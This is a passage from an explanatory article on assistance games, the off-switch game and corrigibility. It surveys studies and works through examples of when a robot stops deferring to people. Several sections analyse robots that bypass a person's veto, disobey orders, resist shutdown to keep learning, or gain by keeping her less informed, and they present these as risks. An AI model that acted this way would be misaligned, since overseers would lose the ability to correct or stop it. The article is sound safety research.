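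These results came from simulated people. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 participants, ten of them men and ten with a technical background. Each cooked four times with a robot that expected to be taught and four times with one that expected an expert. The robot that expected to be taught did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), with a clear advantage when there were five possible recipes but none with fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught, and this may have affected their behaviour and ratings. Several said they had behaved much the same way with both robots.

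The pilot and the simulations both measured success by whether the pair made the right meal. The person could not stop the robot, and the robot never had to choose between its own plan and an instruction. Both tested how useful the robot's help was, and they show that this depends heavily on what the person does to make herself understood.

### Fitting a reward first, or planning while learning

Reward learning, a common way to build a machine that serves a person, estimates her reward function from her behaviour or judgements and then optimises the estimate. It resembles certainty equivalence because the machine treats the estimate as the truth when it optimises. It can be worse, because the machine stops revising its estimate once it has finished fitting the reward, whereas a certainty-equivalent controller revises its estimate after every measurement.

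An assistance robot plans with its whole belief and accounts for what it will learn later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* with showing that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. A small example made for this reference shows where a difference can come from.

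Suppose a robot has two hours to help build a house, and can spend each hour building either the fence or the roof. The fence is worth 0.3 to the owner. The right kind of roof is worth 1 and the wrong kind −1, and the robot cannot replace a roof once it is built. A roof finished in the first hour is worth an extra 0.05 because it keeps the rain out sooner. The robot assigns probability 0.7 to the owner wanting a pitched roof and 0.3 to her wanting a flat one. She is building her own part of the house, and by the end of the first hour the robot will be able to tell from her work which kind she wants.

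| What the robot does | First hour | Second hour | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises its present estimate | Pitched roof, 0.4 + 0.05 | Fence, 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Learns first, then optimises | Watches, 0 | Right roof, 1 | 1.00 |
| Plans with what it will learn | Fence, 0.3 | Right roof, 1 | 1.30 |

A certainty-equivalent robot behaves as in the first row. It updates its estimate after an hour, but by then the roof is up. The robot in the last row does the work it can be sure of and postpones the work that depends on what she wants. It does not probe, since nothing it does in the first hour affects what it sees. Its advantage comes entirely from anticipating the evidence, as a closed-loop controller in Bar-Shalom and Tse's sense does.

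The same example shows how much asking a question is worth. If the owner's work revealed nothing, asking her at the start would raise the expected total from 0.75 to 1.35, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 0.6 to ask. If her work will reveal the answer anyway, asking raises the total only from 1.30 to 1.35. The robot is equally uncertain at the start in both cases, but it has little reason to interrupt her if it expects to learn soon by watching.

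### Probing other drivers

In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fisac test whether anticipating evidence helps a robot that shares the road with people. In their main example, a self-driving car is trying to overtake a human-driven car without knowing how attentive the driver is or whether she prefers the left or right lane. Both can change as they drive. An attentive driver makes room for a car that tries to merge in front of her, but a distracted one does not.

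The car's planner builds a tree of possible futures. For the first few steps, it works out what the car would see along each branch and how its belief would change. After that, it stops updating the belief from observations to save computation, but still plans a separate response for each branch. This is an implicit method of dual control, so the planner needs no added reward for gathering information.

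Hu and Fisac compared it with an explicit dual controller and three planners that did not plan for future learning, including a certainty-equivalent planner. All five planners used the same procedure to infer the driver's state from her past behaviour, so the comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of planning for information. Hu and Fisac varied each planner's settings from cautious to aggressive and ran 100 simulations for each setting.

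The implicit dual planner achieved the best trade-off between performance and safety, and its collision rate stayed below 15% even at its most aggressive setting. The explicit dual planner also avoided most collisions, but its driving cost was consistently higher, even after tuning. In one run, the car approached along the middle of the road, where it could learn which lane the driver preferred and still turn either way. After six seconds her preference changed from the right lane to the left, and the car turned sharply right and avoided her. The planners that did not plan for learning all caused collisions in that run. In another run, the dual planner overtook in six seconds, while another planner spent all ten seconds stuck behind a driver who would have let it pass.

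The drivers were simulated, and the planner was too slow for a real road. It needed about 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step with one other road user, and about four seconds with three. The experiment was also not an assistance game, because the car minimised its own cost and treated the driver's preferences only as something to predict. If the car steers towards a driver to see how she reacts, her alarm doesn't affect its cost unless a designer has included it in the cost function. In an assistance game, her alarm would count automatically because the car would be maximising her reward. The experiment measured safe and efficient driving, and had no way to measure deference.

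### Building a house without the plans

Laidlaw and colleagues studied an assistance game on a much larger scale. In their version of the computer game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the design. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

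No program could list a probability for each design, so the assistant uses a neural network that predicts, from everything that has happened so far, how likely each kind of block is at each position. That still takes 11,000 probabilities (this reference's count). Since the reward counts blocks one at a time, these separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of a move.

The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant combines the two predictions in a tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The program AlphaZero used a similar search to master Go and chess. Each node of the tree is a history of both players' moves, and the network makes new predictions about the design at every node. The search therefore accounts for what the assistant would learn from the person's later moves, as the Bellman equation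 requires.

PPO, a standard learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour directly by trial and error, failed at this task. In tests with a simulated person, the best of its four versions built 7.2% of the house, and the most basic made no net progress. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero's help, the person made 158 placements and removals, and together they completed 79.8%.

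The reward helps to explain why PPO did so badly. Placing a block that has probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half (this reference's derivation). Early in training, almost every block is a bad guess, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO settled on building little or nothing. This resembles turn-off, because in both cases a learner that acts too little gets too little evidence to improve. But PPO's inaction arose during training, whereas while a house is being built, even an idle assistant can learn about the design by watching the person.

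Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make PPO more active by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this variant no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. The shared reward removes that incentive because a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

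They also compared their method with two forms of imitation. One assistant learned to predict the builder's next move, much as a code-completion program predicts what a programmer will type next. The other was trained further to copy an expert human assistant. The table gives the results with a more lifelike simulated person, who combined imitation of real players with planning.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Built by the assistant |
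|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Neither kind of imitation performed nearly as well. But the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from planning for future evidence. Measuring that would require an assistant that made the same predictions about the design but whose search ignored what it would learn later, similar to the baselines in the driving study. Laidlaw and colleagues did test the trained network without search, and it performed just as well, apparently because it had learned the results of the planning by the end of training.

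In a study with human players, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the copying assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. Participants also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

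Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls one block too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is the experiment's closest parallel to the off-switch game, because the assistant treated the player's intervention as evidence about what she wanted. However, it did not have to wait for approval before building, and the player had no command that would stop it. The study measured how much the assistant helped and how helpful people found it. A correction that contradicted one of the assistant's confident predictions would have been a better test of deference, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not report results for such cases.

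The training also treated the person as part of the environment. The simulated players followed fixed policies that did not adapt to the assistant, so they could teach only to the extent that the recorded players had. Fixing the policies makes the game easier to solve and brings it closer to ordinary dual control, where the plant's law is also fixed. It also makes the assistant's understanding of people depend on how well the small sample of recorded players, five people in 18 sessions, represents them.

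### Learning to understand each other

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues return to the case where a person and an assistant both adapt, and ask what guarantees are possible. In their version of the game, the person may want something different in every round. She sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Because her preference can change each round, the assistant cannot estimate a single θ. It learns how to respond to each of her actions, while she learns which actions get the response she wants.

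Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight. Even finding the best pair of policies is hard. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies (this reference's count). They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best total in the long run, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. They also give algorithms that reach this fraction.

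The method relies on diminishing returns. Each response the assistant learns gives the person another option, and an extra option is worth less when she already has many. This allows an efficient search for a good joint plan. The person's algorithm calculates such a plan from her past preferences and follows her half of it, changing the plan as rarely as possible. The assistant's algorithm tries responses, tracks the rewards and adapts quickly when the person's behaviour changes.

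Over T rounds, the shortfall from 63% of the best total grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving this bound on the average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the pair agree beforehand on a code, in which she uses certain strings of actions to tell the assistant which policy to use, the shortfall grows only about as fast as √T, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. With the code, the assistant doesn't have to find her new policy by trial and error.

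Two features limit what this implies for real assistants. The guarantee covers a person who follows the prescribed algorithm, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether people behave similarly. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas the robot in the original game has to infer it from what the person does. Seeing the reward gives the assistant a source of information other than the person's choices, and in the off-switch game such a source can weaken the reason to defer.

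The guarantee also concerns average performance, which is a poor measure of whether an assistant will stop when told to. Suppose the best pair would earn 1 in every round, and the person tells the assistant to stop once in a thousand rounds. An assistant that ignored her and earned nothing in those rounds would still earn 99.9% of the best total, far more than the guarantee requires.

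## What happens to deference as the uncertainty shrinks

An assistant that learns what a person wants has less and less to gain from asking her. In the off-switch game, the incentive to defer (Δ) shrinks towards zero as the robot's belief narrows, even if the person always chooses well. If she sometimes makes mistakes, or if asking costs her something, the incentive reaches zero while the robot is still unsure, so deference ends before the uncertainty does. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

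### When the robot is more confident than the person is reliable

Suppose a plan is worth +1 to the person with probability q and −1 otherwise, and she judges it wrongly with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If the robot defers, she lets a good plan through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e = q − e.

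When q is above one half, deferring is better than acting only if q is less than 1 − e. The robot therefore acts alone once its confidence in the plan exceeds the person's reliability. The owner of the papers had to meet the same test, but here q rises as the robot learns, so it can defer to a person at first and bypass her later.

If she is right nine times in ten, the robot stops deferring at q = 0.9, when it still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, almost half that of a fair coin toss. Deferring remains the better choice all the way to certainty only if the person never errs. Once certain, the robot is indifferent between deferring and not deferring.

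If the robot rates 1,000 plans at q = 0.95 and its ratings are accurate, 50 of them are harmful. A person who is right nine times in ten would stop 45 of the harmful plans, but she would also stop 95 of the 950 good ones. The robot therefore does better by 50 units if it acts alone, but all 50 harmful plans then go ahead.

The threshold follows from the general formula for Δ, the advantage of deferring over acting. Δ equals the probability that she refuses, multiplied by the harm the robot would expect from the plan if she did. So a robot inclined to act will defer only as long as her refusal would change its decision. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes agents that accept redirection when a person's instructions reduce their uncertainty about what to value. But an instruction can reduce uncertainty without changing the decision. At q = 0.95, for example, her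 refusal would lower the robot's probability that the plan is good to about 0.68, and the robot would still want to go ahead.

The threshold is higher when more is at stake. If a bad plan is worth −100 instead of −1, and she is still right nine times in ten, the robot defers until it is about 99.9% sure that the plan is good. The higher threshold helps only if the robot knows how bad the harm could be, and it may be unsure of that too.

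Deference can also end early when the belief is bell-shaped. In the earlier calculation for a fallible person and a plan with an expected utility of 1, the incentive to defer reaches zero at a σ of about 1.07, when the robot still gives the plan a 17.5% chance of being harmful.

This assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate. If only 70% of the plans it rates at 0.95 turn out to be good, acting alone is worth 0.4 on average and deferring is worth 0.6. The robot would still act alone, because by its own figures that is the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an agent overconfident about utilities will be difficult to correct.

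### When asking has a cost

If asking reduces the payoff by c, the threshold falls to 1 − e − c. In this example, a c of 0.01 has the same effect as one extra mistake in every hundred judgements, and a robot that serves a perfectly rational person will bypass her once it is more than 99% sure. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post, Freedman and Gleave show that small changes to three assumptions behind the off-switch result can produce agents that are not corrigible. The assumptions are that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that asking her does not reduce the payoff. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since behaviour that falls short of it might still prevent the worst outcomes.

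A second example shows how soon a small loss from deferring can end deference. The person is rational, and the robot's belief about the plan's value, U, is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The robot watches her deal with similar matters, and each observation measures U with noise variance 4. After n observations, the variance of its belief is 4/(4 + n). The table keeps the mean at 1 to isolate the effect of shrinking uncertainty.

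| Observations | σ | Probability that the plan is harmful | Gain from asking, before the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.110 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.079 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.057 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.0122 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.042 | 0.0098 |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot stops asking after the eighth observation, when it still gives the plan a 4% chance of being harmful. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 only delays this to the twentieth observation, because the gain from asking falls almost exponentially as observations accumulate.

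In practice the mean would also change, and the stopping point depends heavily on its value. With the mean held at 1.5 and a cost of 0.01, the robot stops after the third observation. With the mean at 0.5, it stops after the thirty-second. A robot whose estimate of a plan becomes strongly favorable therefore stops asking much sooner than one whose estimate stays only mildly favorable, even if both have seen equally good evidence.

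Planning ahead makes the robot ask for longer, just as it makes a dual controller probe more. Suppose the robot will face the same plan ten times, so that one answer settles all ten decisions. It then weighs ten times the gain against a single penalty of 0.01 for asking. This is equivalent to a penalty of 0.001 per decision, so the robot keeps asking until the twentieth observation. The gain from each decision still shrinks, so planning for more decisions delays the point at which the robot stops asking but doesn't remove it.

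An agent can lose much more by waiting for an answer when other agents are involved, because one of them may act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer when acting alone still defer when acting alongside others.

### Learning from a person without yielding to her

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by deferring, and another source of information could give it a reason to disable the switch. Most assistants have other sources, such as a person's past choices, her messages and how she works.

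Let q be 0.7 and let the person be right nine times in ten. Acting at once is worth 0.4 and deferring is worth 0.6. Now suppose the robot can instead infer her preference from her past behaviour and act on that. If the inference is correct 95% of the time, this is worth 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.65, so the robot should not defer. If it is correct 85% of the time, this is worth 0.55, so the robot should defer. The break-even point is 90%, her own reliability. The robot starts out equally uncertain in both cases, so its initial uncertainty does not determine whether it will defer.

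The robot can also combine the two sources. Suppose its reading is correct 85% of the time and its errors are independent of hers. A favourable reading raises q to 0.93, which is above her reliability, so the robot acts alone. An unfavourable reading lowers q to 0.29, and the robot asks her. This policy is worth 0.619, slightly more than always deferring, and under it the robot consults her only about plans it already doubts.

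This small gain comes with many more dangerous mistakes. Out of 1,000 plans, about 70 harmful ones would go ahead, compared with 30 if the robot always deferred. The policy still has the higher expected value because about 60 more good plans also go ahead, and a lost benefit counts as much as an equal harm in this example. If a person cares more about preventing harm than about missing benefits, the robot's utilities would need to reflect that.

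A robot could read a person's preferences and leave its off switch connected, so that it learns from two sources and she keeps her veto. But once the robot has taken its reading, it will calculate that the veto is worth keeping only if her refusal could still change which action it judges best. Each additional source of evidence about her preferences makes this less likely, unless the evidence lowers the robot's confidence.

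### Knowing what she wants and knowing the facts

A robot that has learned a person's preferences completely may still have a reason to defer to her, because she may know facts that it doesn't. Suppose it knows that the owner of the papers would keep any legal documents and throw out everything else. It doesn't know whether the box contains legal documents, but she packed it herself, so it can find out by asking her.

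However, the robot may also know facts that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the off-switch game to cases where each side sees only part of the situation. The robot and the person still want the same outcome, the person is perfectly rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

In the paper's main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes a program that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant can see which kind it has written. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

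| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to decide knowing only her own version. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she stops it, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she allows it. This gives an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and wait only when it has modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore does best by bypassing her half the time, even though she is rational and it shares her goal.

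With legacy code, this policy leads her to stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Her reasoning is sound, but she doesn't know which kind of code she is judging. From the assistant's point of view, she approves the worse plan, so the assistant does better not to defer.

Garber and colleagues also prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing useful to the person's, a case that includes the original off-switch game. If the person's observations add nothing useful to the assistant's, never deferring is optimal. This second case matters for a robot that keeps learning, because once it knows everything relevant that the person knows about her preferences and the situation, it can make every decision itself without any loss in expected payoff.

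Between these extremes, giving the person more information does not always make the assistant defer more. Suppose the file example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. One type of code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions, and the other is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting, with an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, it does best by running the first type at once and waiting only with the second, with an expected payoff of 4/3. When the assistant waits under this policy, she can infer that the code is of the second type and stop it on version 1.0, the only version where it does harm.

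Garber and colleagues find the same effects when the person ignores what the assistant's waiting implies and decides only from what she sees herself. In another example with such a person, giving her more information lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. An assistant that maximised her payoff would then have a reason to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues note that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If it doesn't, an assistant that bypasses her in these games to avoid shutdown could be worrying, even though the optimal policy gives her the highest payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites their result as directly relevant to oversight when people and the systems they supervise differ in capability.

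### When the two can talk first

The assistant bypasses the person in the file example because it can't tell her what it knows. If it could tell her which kind of code it had written, she would make the right choice every time, and always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can report its whole observation to the person. But if the person can report her whole observation to the assistant, never deferring is optimal.

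Restricting what a person can tell an assistant can make it defer to her less, even if the designer hoped it would leave more decisions to her. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the person sees one of four numbers and the assistant sees one of five letters. Without messages, the best policy earns 1 and the assistant waits in 20% of cases. If she can first send it a single bit, the best policy earns 1.3 and the assistant waits in 40% of cases.

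Messages from the assistant can also reduce deference. In the example meant to prove this, the assistant sees one of three situations. Without messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it can earn 9.75 by waiting only in the first two situations, where the human needs to know which one has arisen, and acting alone in the third. With three messages, it can report exactly which situation it sees and can always wait again. However, the assistant with two messages could also earn 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for two of the situations, so the example does not show that it must defer less. Increasing the smallest positive payoff in the third situation by half fixes this, because acting alone there then earns 9.875 and always waiting still earns 9.75. The third situation can be made arbitrarily common, so a second message can turn an assistant that always waits into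 one that almost never does.

### Obedience over time

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets the robot learn from a person's orders and examines how its obedience changes. In each round of the paper's assistance game, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. She sometimes orders an action that is not the best one for her. The robot's action in one round does not affect the next, so the robot has no reason to probe.

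A simple case shows why obedience falls. Suppose that the same one of two actions is right for her every time, that each of her orders is correct with probability 0.9, and that the robot at first considers both actions equally likely to be right. Its best policy is to follow the majority of her orders so far, including the latest. It obeys the first order and loses nothing by obeying the second. It disobeys the third if that order contradicts two earlier orders that agree, which happens 9% of the time. Its third choice is correct 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for her order. After the fifth order, its choice is correct more than 99% of the time.

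Milli and colleagues prove general versions of these results. In any round, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and the two behave identically in every round only if the person is perfectly rational. If the robot's estimate of her preferences converges to the truth, it ends up following her orders only when they are optimal. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, but the gain takes longer to reach because her orders are weaker evidence of her preferences. In simulations with ten actions and ten features of each action, obedience also fell as the robot learned.

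Obedience in this sense is the probability that the robot's action matches her order, and it can stay high after deference has ended. In the two-action example, it falls from 100% and settles at 90%, because 90% of her orders are for the action the robot would have chosen anyway. Eventually a new order has almost no influence on what the robot does. An observer who counted only how often the robot complied would therefore underestimate how much control she had lost.

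The robot's early behaviour depends on how it estimates her preferences. One common method chooses the preferences that make her past orders most probable, without using a prior. Milli and colleagues prove that if she is noisily rational, a robot using this method will obey her first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences would do so. It also acts the same even if it misjudges how error-prone she is, whereas the optimal robot may not.

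In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model of a person's preferences left out relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and it still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

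They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, then calculates how many it would have followed if each had been the first. A robot with a complete model should have followed nearly all of them, so if the share is much lower, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered some of the reward a robot with missing features would otherwise have lost. The check relies on the guarantee about first orders, and they know of no equally simple test for a robot that follows the optimal policy.

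## When the robot has learned all it can

A robot that learns from a person's orders ends up following only those it would have carried out anyway. Whether this matters depends on what the robot has learned. If it knows what she wants, her orders have become unnecessary. If it is confident and mistaken, she needs to be able to correct it, and by its own reckoning it has no reason to let her. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

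### Certain and right, or certain and wrong

According to Ritschel, a cautious adaptive controller behaves like a certainty-equivalent one when the variance of the parameter estimate shrinks to zero, but neither necessarily behaves like a controller that knows the true parameters. If the estimate is correct but the variance is still positive, the certainty-equivalent controller behaves like the one that knows the true parameters, while the cautious controller still acts cautiously. All three behave the same only when the estimate is correct and the variance is zero.

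The plant y = bu + noise shows how much the difference matters. If the true gain b and the target are both 1, a controller that knows b applies an input of 1. The last column leaves out the noise.

| Estimated gain | Variance | Certainty-equivalent input | Cautious input | Squared error of the cautious controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
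| −0.5 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 9 |

A controller that is certain of the wrong sign has nine times the squared error of one that applies no input, whose squared error would be 1. With an estimate of −0.5 and a variance of 1, doubt would have limited the input to −0.4 and the squared error to 1.96. A variance of zero means only that the controller no longer doubts its estimate, which may still be wrong.

The off-switch game has the same limits. If the robot is certain and right, it makes the choice a rational person would have made, so she loses nothing when it stops asking. If its estimate is right but uncertain, it still asks, which is harmless with a rational person. If it is certain and wrong, it also stops asking, and if she objects, it treats her objection as a mistake.

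### The argument from full updating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty about preferences cannot make a machine accept correction, because the machine can resolve the uncertainty without doing so. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He is criticizing the research programme of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which developed the off-switch game and assistance games.

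Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates the argument with a machine that has three equally probable theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine drops the blue theory. If it guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right, and making some of each would secure half the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves. Shutdown is then the best choice if they would achieve more than half of what the machine could achieve with full knowledge. With n theories left, that threshold is 1/n, so this reason for accepting shutdown gets stronger as the machine's uncertainty grows.

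Yudkowsky points to an option missing from that comparison. The machine could refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is correct, and then act on it. This yields nearly the full value if finding out takes little effort, however many theories the machine started with. More uncertainty reduces the value of guessing more than the value of learning, so the machine does better to study people than to obey them.

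In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten printed, Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself a plan, and that people may have reasons to stop it, for example if the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. In the off-switch game, the robot would announce this plan like any other and leave the decision to the person. If she is rational, an order to switch off shows that she is better off without the robot, even counting everything it would later learn and do for her. A robot that considers her rational will therefore obey. It will refuse only if it thinks she may be mistaken and is more confident in its plan than in her judgement. This is the same comparison as in the one-round game, with "stay on and learn" as the plan.

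An example shows when her order can change the machine's decision. Suppose that under each of the three theories, people reach 0.5 by themselves and a fully informed machine reaches 1. Suppose also that there is a fourth theory, with a prior probability of 5%, under which she does not want the machine running at all and staying on does her a harm of 2. She orders a shutdown with probability 0.9 if the fourth theory is true and 0.1 otherwise. Before any order, the machine does better to stay on, because the expected gain is 0.475 and the expected harm is 0.1. Her order raises the probability of the fourth theory to about 32%, which raises the expected harm to 0.64 and lowers the expected gain to 0.34, so the machine accepts shutdown. If the prior probability were one in a thousand, the harm would have to exceed 55 for her order to change the decision, and if it were zero, no order could change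 it.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a machine averages over uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, and then acts as though it had a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot averaged in this way when it made 90 staples. Yudkowsky adds that a machine can stop exploring while it is still uncertain. Like a dual controller, it stops when further evidence is worth less than the effort of gathering it.

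This kind of uncertainty can easily arise with preferences, because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of wants and mistakes. Suppose a person approves nine out of ten plans of a certain type. Either the plans are good for her and she judges correctly 90% of the time, or they are bad for her and she judges wrongly 90% of the time. A robot that starts with probability 0.8 for the first explanation will still have 0.8 after seeing a million of her decisions, because both explanations predict the same record. If a good plan is worth +1 and a bad one −1, the expected value of going ahead is 0.6, so the robot goes ahead. If a bad plan is worth −5 instead, the expected value is −0.2, so it holds back. The uncertainty still affects what the robot does, but it gives the robot no reason to consult her.

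Making the robot believe that it cannot learn a person's preferences by watching her would not keep it deferential. Deferring is useful only if her decisions depend on what is good for her, and a robot that believes they do can also learn from them. If it believes they don't, it has no more reason to respect the off switch than one pressed at random. This argument has a gap, because a specific proposal may prompt a judgement that her past behaviour would not have revealed. The robot then has a reason to ask her, though this doesn't give it a reason to yield to her answer.

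The last part of the argument is that the robot may resist while it is still uncertain about human preferences. It can't predict which preferences it will discover, since otherwise it would already believe in them. But it may predict that, whatever it discovers, it will want to continue without interference. By Good's theorem, further information then has no value, so the robot can decide to resist now. This inference is valid, but it applies only if the robot can rule out discovering that it should have stopped. In the calculation above, the robot with a 5% prior for the fourth theory could not rule that out, and it accepted shutdown.

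*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a small example in which a robot resists shutdown only because it expects to learn more. The off-switch game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person, who is rational, tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action would harm her. In a one-round game it would shut down, but here it has 99 rounds left in which the other action might be good. If that action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on and proposing it is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. The robot therefore does nothing for one round and then proposes the other action.

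The robot in this example disobeys, but it doesn't carry out the action she refused. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving her a third answer, "wait", which lets her reject a proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses to shut the robot down, it can infer that none of its actions is worth taking. This works because the robot's model includes every reason she could have for each answer. If she shut the robot down because it was faulty, and its model didn't include that reason, it would draw the wrong conclusion.

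### If the robot is right

Defenders of assistance games reply that the argument mixes two problems. In its usual examples, the robot gives the person's real preferences a probability of zero, and everyone agrees that such a robot is dangerous. The other problem is a robot that does consider her real preferences, learns carefully, and still refuses to shut down. If it is right that shutdown would be bad for her, obeying would have harmed her. Otherwise it has false beliefs, and a machine with false beliefs can do harm under almost any safety scheme. Some defenders go further and call it unreasonable to demand that the robot always obey, because this asks a rational learner never to conclude that the person correcting it may be confused.

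This reply leaves the person unable to tell whether a robot that refuses to be switched off is right or wrong, unless she has another way to check its beliefs. The robot would refuse and give the same reason in either case. The off switch was supposed to be useful when she had no other way to check.

The argument is therefore strongest as a claim that uncertainty about preferences can't replace a correctly specified learner. Many researchers expect that nobody will be able to specify a learner that converges on human preferences, so they want machines to accept correction so that an imperfect learner won't be fatal. Uncertainty provides this protection only while the robot is still learning. After that, safety depends on what the robot has learned, and the designer again has to specify a learner that converges on human preferences.

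There are three reasons to think that a fully updated robot may not need to defer, or that the need is not yet urgent, although none of them would make it defer. Robots may be far from learning all they can, and a robot that is still uncertain may defer enough in the meantime. The worst outcomes are also the easiest to rule out, since a robot doesn't need subtle evidence to learn that people don't want to be killed. Research on how people make decisions might improve quickly enough to keep supplying robots with an adequate model of people.

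Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, addresses part of the problem. According to *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review by a researcher who had spent two summers at his centre, Russell wants designers to ensure that the learner's model includes the true preferences (realizability), and wants robots to be able to add features that their models lacked at the start. The reviewer considers this a partial answer to misspecification, but does not see how it deals with a robot that works out a person's entire pattern of behaviour, updates on it and then refuses correction. The reviewer allows that this might be acceptable if the pattern revealed the person's preferences, but that would require a good enough account of her mistakes and beliefs, and a way to identify her in the robot's model of the world. The reviewer worries more generally that the approach needs many components to be right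 enough.

### What Russell and Yudkowsky still dispute

Russell and Yudkowsky agree on the mathematics of a robot that has nothing more to learn, and that a rule for learning preferences would be a real advance on writing the preferences down. Russell compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky grants that the rule is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences. But he thinks it would only be progress towards a machine that never needs to be stopped, and would not help us build one that we can stop.

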